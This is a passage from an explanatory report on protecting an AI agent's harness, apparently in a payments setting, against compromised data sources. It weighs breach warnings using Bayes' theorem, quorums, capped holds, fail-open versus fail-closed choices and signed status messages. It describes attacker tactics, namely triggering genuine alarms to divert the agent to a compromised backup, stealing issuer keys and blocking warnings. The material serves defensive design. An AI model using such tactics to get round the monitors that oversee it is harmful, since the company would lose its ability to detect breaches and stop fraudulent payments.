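Alarm fatigue also affects the people who supervise the agent. A finance manager who has to approve releases after a false alarm every two days may start approving them without looking. An operator should therefore count how many decisions its rules send to each person, and send only the ones where that person has information the software lacks.

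### Using genuine warnings to disrupt or divert

An attacker can trigger a false warning without forging it. Suspicious traffic sent to an uncompromised database could set off an alarm, which a legitimate monitor would then sign and send correctly. Uetz and colleagues describe the same trick being used against human teams, with attackers launching a noisy attack on a web server while they move quietly through another part of the network.

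The simplest reason for an attacker to cause false alarms is to stop work. If every alarm quarantines the supplier database for a day, an attacker who causes one alarm a day can keep it out of use indefinitely. The company may then turn off automatic quarantine, which would help an attacker planning a real break-in.

An attacker can gain more by using a false alarm to drive the agent to another source. Suppose the harness switches the agent to a backup supplier list whenever the main database is under suspicion. An attacker who controls the backup gains nothing while the agent uses the main database, so the attacker sets off an alarm on the main database. The warning is authentic and comes from the right issuer, but it causes the agent to move from sound data to false data.

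Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose the backup also has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, and that an attacker who controls it has a 50% chance of causing an alarm about the main database that day. After such an alarm, the probability that the backup is compromised rises to about 4.4%. The probability that the main database is compromised is now about 7.9%, so switching reduces the risk much less than it seems to. The 50% is a guess, but if an attacker can benefit from the switch, the warning is some evidence that the system the agent switches to is compromised.

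The operator should choose backup data sources before any incident, and a notice should never be able to name a replacement. The agent should check a new account number from the backup the same way it would check one from the suspect database. Often it would do better not to switch and to call the supplier instead.

### When an issuer is compromised

An attacker who steals the administrator's private key can sign false warnings and false all-clears, or simply stop the administrator's systems from sending anything.

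If an issuer of warnings is compromised, another issuer has to warn the harness, and that one may be compromised too. For example, the network monitor may report that an attacker has the administrator's key, while the agent also receives a notice, signed with that key, that the monitor is compromised. Both messages have valid signatures, so if the two sources were equally reliable beforehand, the agent can't tell from the messages which to believe. A third issuer could settle the matter, but it could also be compromised.

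The chain of checks has to end with something that the harness doesn't verify through another message. The company could keep a key offline in a safe and use it only to add or remove issuers, or it could require two named managers to change the list of issuers in person. Either procedure can fail, but an attacker would have to reach the safe or a person instead of a server.

While the two issuers accuse each other, the harness can suspend their power to lift holds but still treat their warnings as weak evidence, enough to justify a phone call. Someone with a stolen key could then delay a payment but not release one. The harness can still give warnings from before the theft their usual weight if it logged them when they arrived.

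### Quorums and other safeguards

A quorum requires several issuers to agree before the harness acts. Suppose three independent issuers watch each source, and each issuer has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate.

| Warnings required | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Issuers an attacker needs to cause a false warning | Issuers an attacker needs to silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 3.0% | 1 | 3 |
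| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two of three issuers to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. The 50 sources would produce one false quorum about every 67 days, and a quorum would be 77% likely to be right. Requiring all three would make false warnings almost impossible, but an attacker could then prevent any response by silencing one issuer.

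These results assume that the issuers' false alarms are independent. Suppose one in ten of each issuer's false alarms comes from an event that sets off all three, such as a software update. A false two-of-three quorum would then occur about every 16 days, and the probability that a quorum is right would fall to 44%. An attacker could also set off all three issuers by staging suspicious traffic, if they all watch that traffic. The attacker would find it harder to fool both an administrator who examines the records and a bank that receives complaints about missing payments.

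Many sources don't have three observers to form a quorum. The alerts that followed Koi's report on the postmark-mcp package may only have repeated its finding, so a company that required a quorum could have waited much longer to act. It makes more sense to let one issuer trigger a phone call or a short hold, and require a quorum before a long quarantine.

Limiting what a warning can do also limits the damage from a bad issuer. The harness could let the monitor suspend payments to new accounts for up to four hours and suspend at most three sources at once, whatever its messages request. A real attack might affect twenty sources, so warnings above the limit should go straight to a person, because discarding them could mean ignoring that attack.

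Unlike a hold after a confirmed breach, a hold placed after an unconfirmed alert could expire after a few hours, which limits the disruption from a false alarm. An intruder might wait for it to expire, so payments to new accounts should still require a phone call afterwards. An attacker could also keep a four-hour hold in place by triggering another alert every four hours. After the second alert with the same cause, a person should investigate, and the harness should stop extending the hold automatically.

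Track records can help an agent decide which issuers to trust, but they build up slowly. If an administrator has sent five warnings and all were true, the record is still statistically compatible with up to 45% of such warnings being false. Breaches that the issuer missed may never enter the record. An attacker can also ruin a good monitor's record by provoking false alarms before the real attack. If an issuer's key is stolen, its earlier record is no guide to warnings the thief sends with that key.

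### What silence means

Most of the time, no warning arrives. If the issuer detects 90% of breaches on the day they happen and its messages always get through, a day without a warning lowers the probability of a breach that day from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If an intruder blocks the warning half the time, the probability falls only to about 1 in 1,800. If the intruder can always block it, silence is no evidence that the source is sound.

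Many breaches also go undetected for days. Target began investigating twelve days after the first FireEye alerts, so a morning without visible trouble is weak evidence that no one broke in the night before.

Browsers have faced silence when checking for revoked certificates. The authority that issued a certificate can revoke it early, for instance after someone steals the site's private key. A browser could check with the authority that the certificate is still valid before showing the page. Sometimes no answer comes because the authority's server is down or a hotel's network blocks the request until the guest logs in.

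Browsers have often loaded a page even when they couldn't check whether the site's certificate had been revoked. Continuing when a check can't be completed is called failing open, while refusing to load the page would be failing closed. Failing open keeps the web working during an outage, but it also lets attackers get around the check. An attacker who uses a stolen key to impersonate a site usually has to control the victim's connection, so they can also block the revocation check.

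An agent's harness faces the same choice if it can't reach the service that sends breach notices. The right answer depends on the action, for the same reasons as after a warning:

- A large payment to a new account should fail closed, because the company may not get the money back.
- A payment to an account on the bank's own list can fail open.
- The alert about a patient's potassium should fail open, with a note that the harness couldn't check the results system for breach notices.

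### Regular signed status messages

When a harness receives no warnings, it can't determine whether there is no news or someone is blocking it, unless the issuer also sends signed messages stating that it knows of no compromise. These messages are different from the all-clear that ends a particular hold. Web servers can similarly send the browser a recent signed statement that their certificate is still good. Some certificates require this statement, so a browser that enforces the requirement can treat a missing one as a failure.

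Suppose the administrator's system sends a message every ten minutes with the time, a serial number and the status of all 50 sources. If an intruder blocks a warning about the supplier database, the next status message will include that warning. If the intruder blocks that message too, the harness will detect that it is missing. The intruder can't replace it with an old message, because the time and serial number would be wrong.

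The company has to decide how long a gap to accept. If a message is due every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, and one in a thousand goes missing by accident, holding payments after a single missing message would stop work about once a week. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would almost eliminate accidental stops except during real outages, but it would let an intruder hide a warning for nearly half an hour. The harness could apply the stricter limit only to large payments, or request a fresh message just before each large payment.

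Status messages also reveal a broken connection before anyone needs to use it. Before the Überlingen collision, a regular test call could have shown the controller in Karlsruhe that he couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

Status messages use almost no resources, and the harness can check them without adding anything to the model's prompt. But a machine has to sign them around the clock, so its key must stay on a connected computer, where an intruder is more likely to find it. The issuer should therefore use a separate key that can only sign status messages. An intruder who stole it could falsely report that all was well, but couldn't lift a hold.

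A status message also contains only what the issuer knows. Until 12 December, Target's security team could have honestly reported no known compromise, because it had judged that the alerts needed no immediate follow-up. If a program repeats "no known compromise" while no one is watching the sources, the messages prove only that the connection works.

If a harness stops work whenever status messages stop, attackers can also disrupt the company just by cutting the connection. The response to missing messages should be as limited as the response to an unconfirmed alert. The harness can hold payments to new accounts, continue its other work, and have someone phone the administrator.
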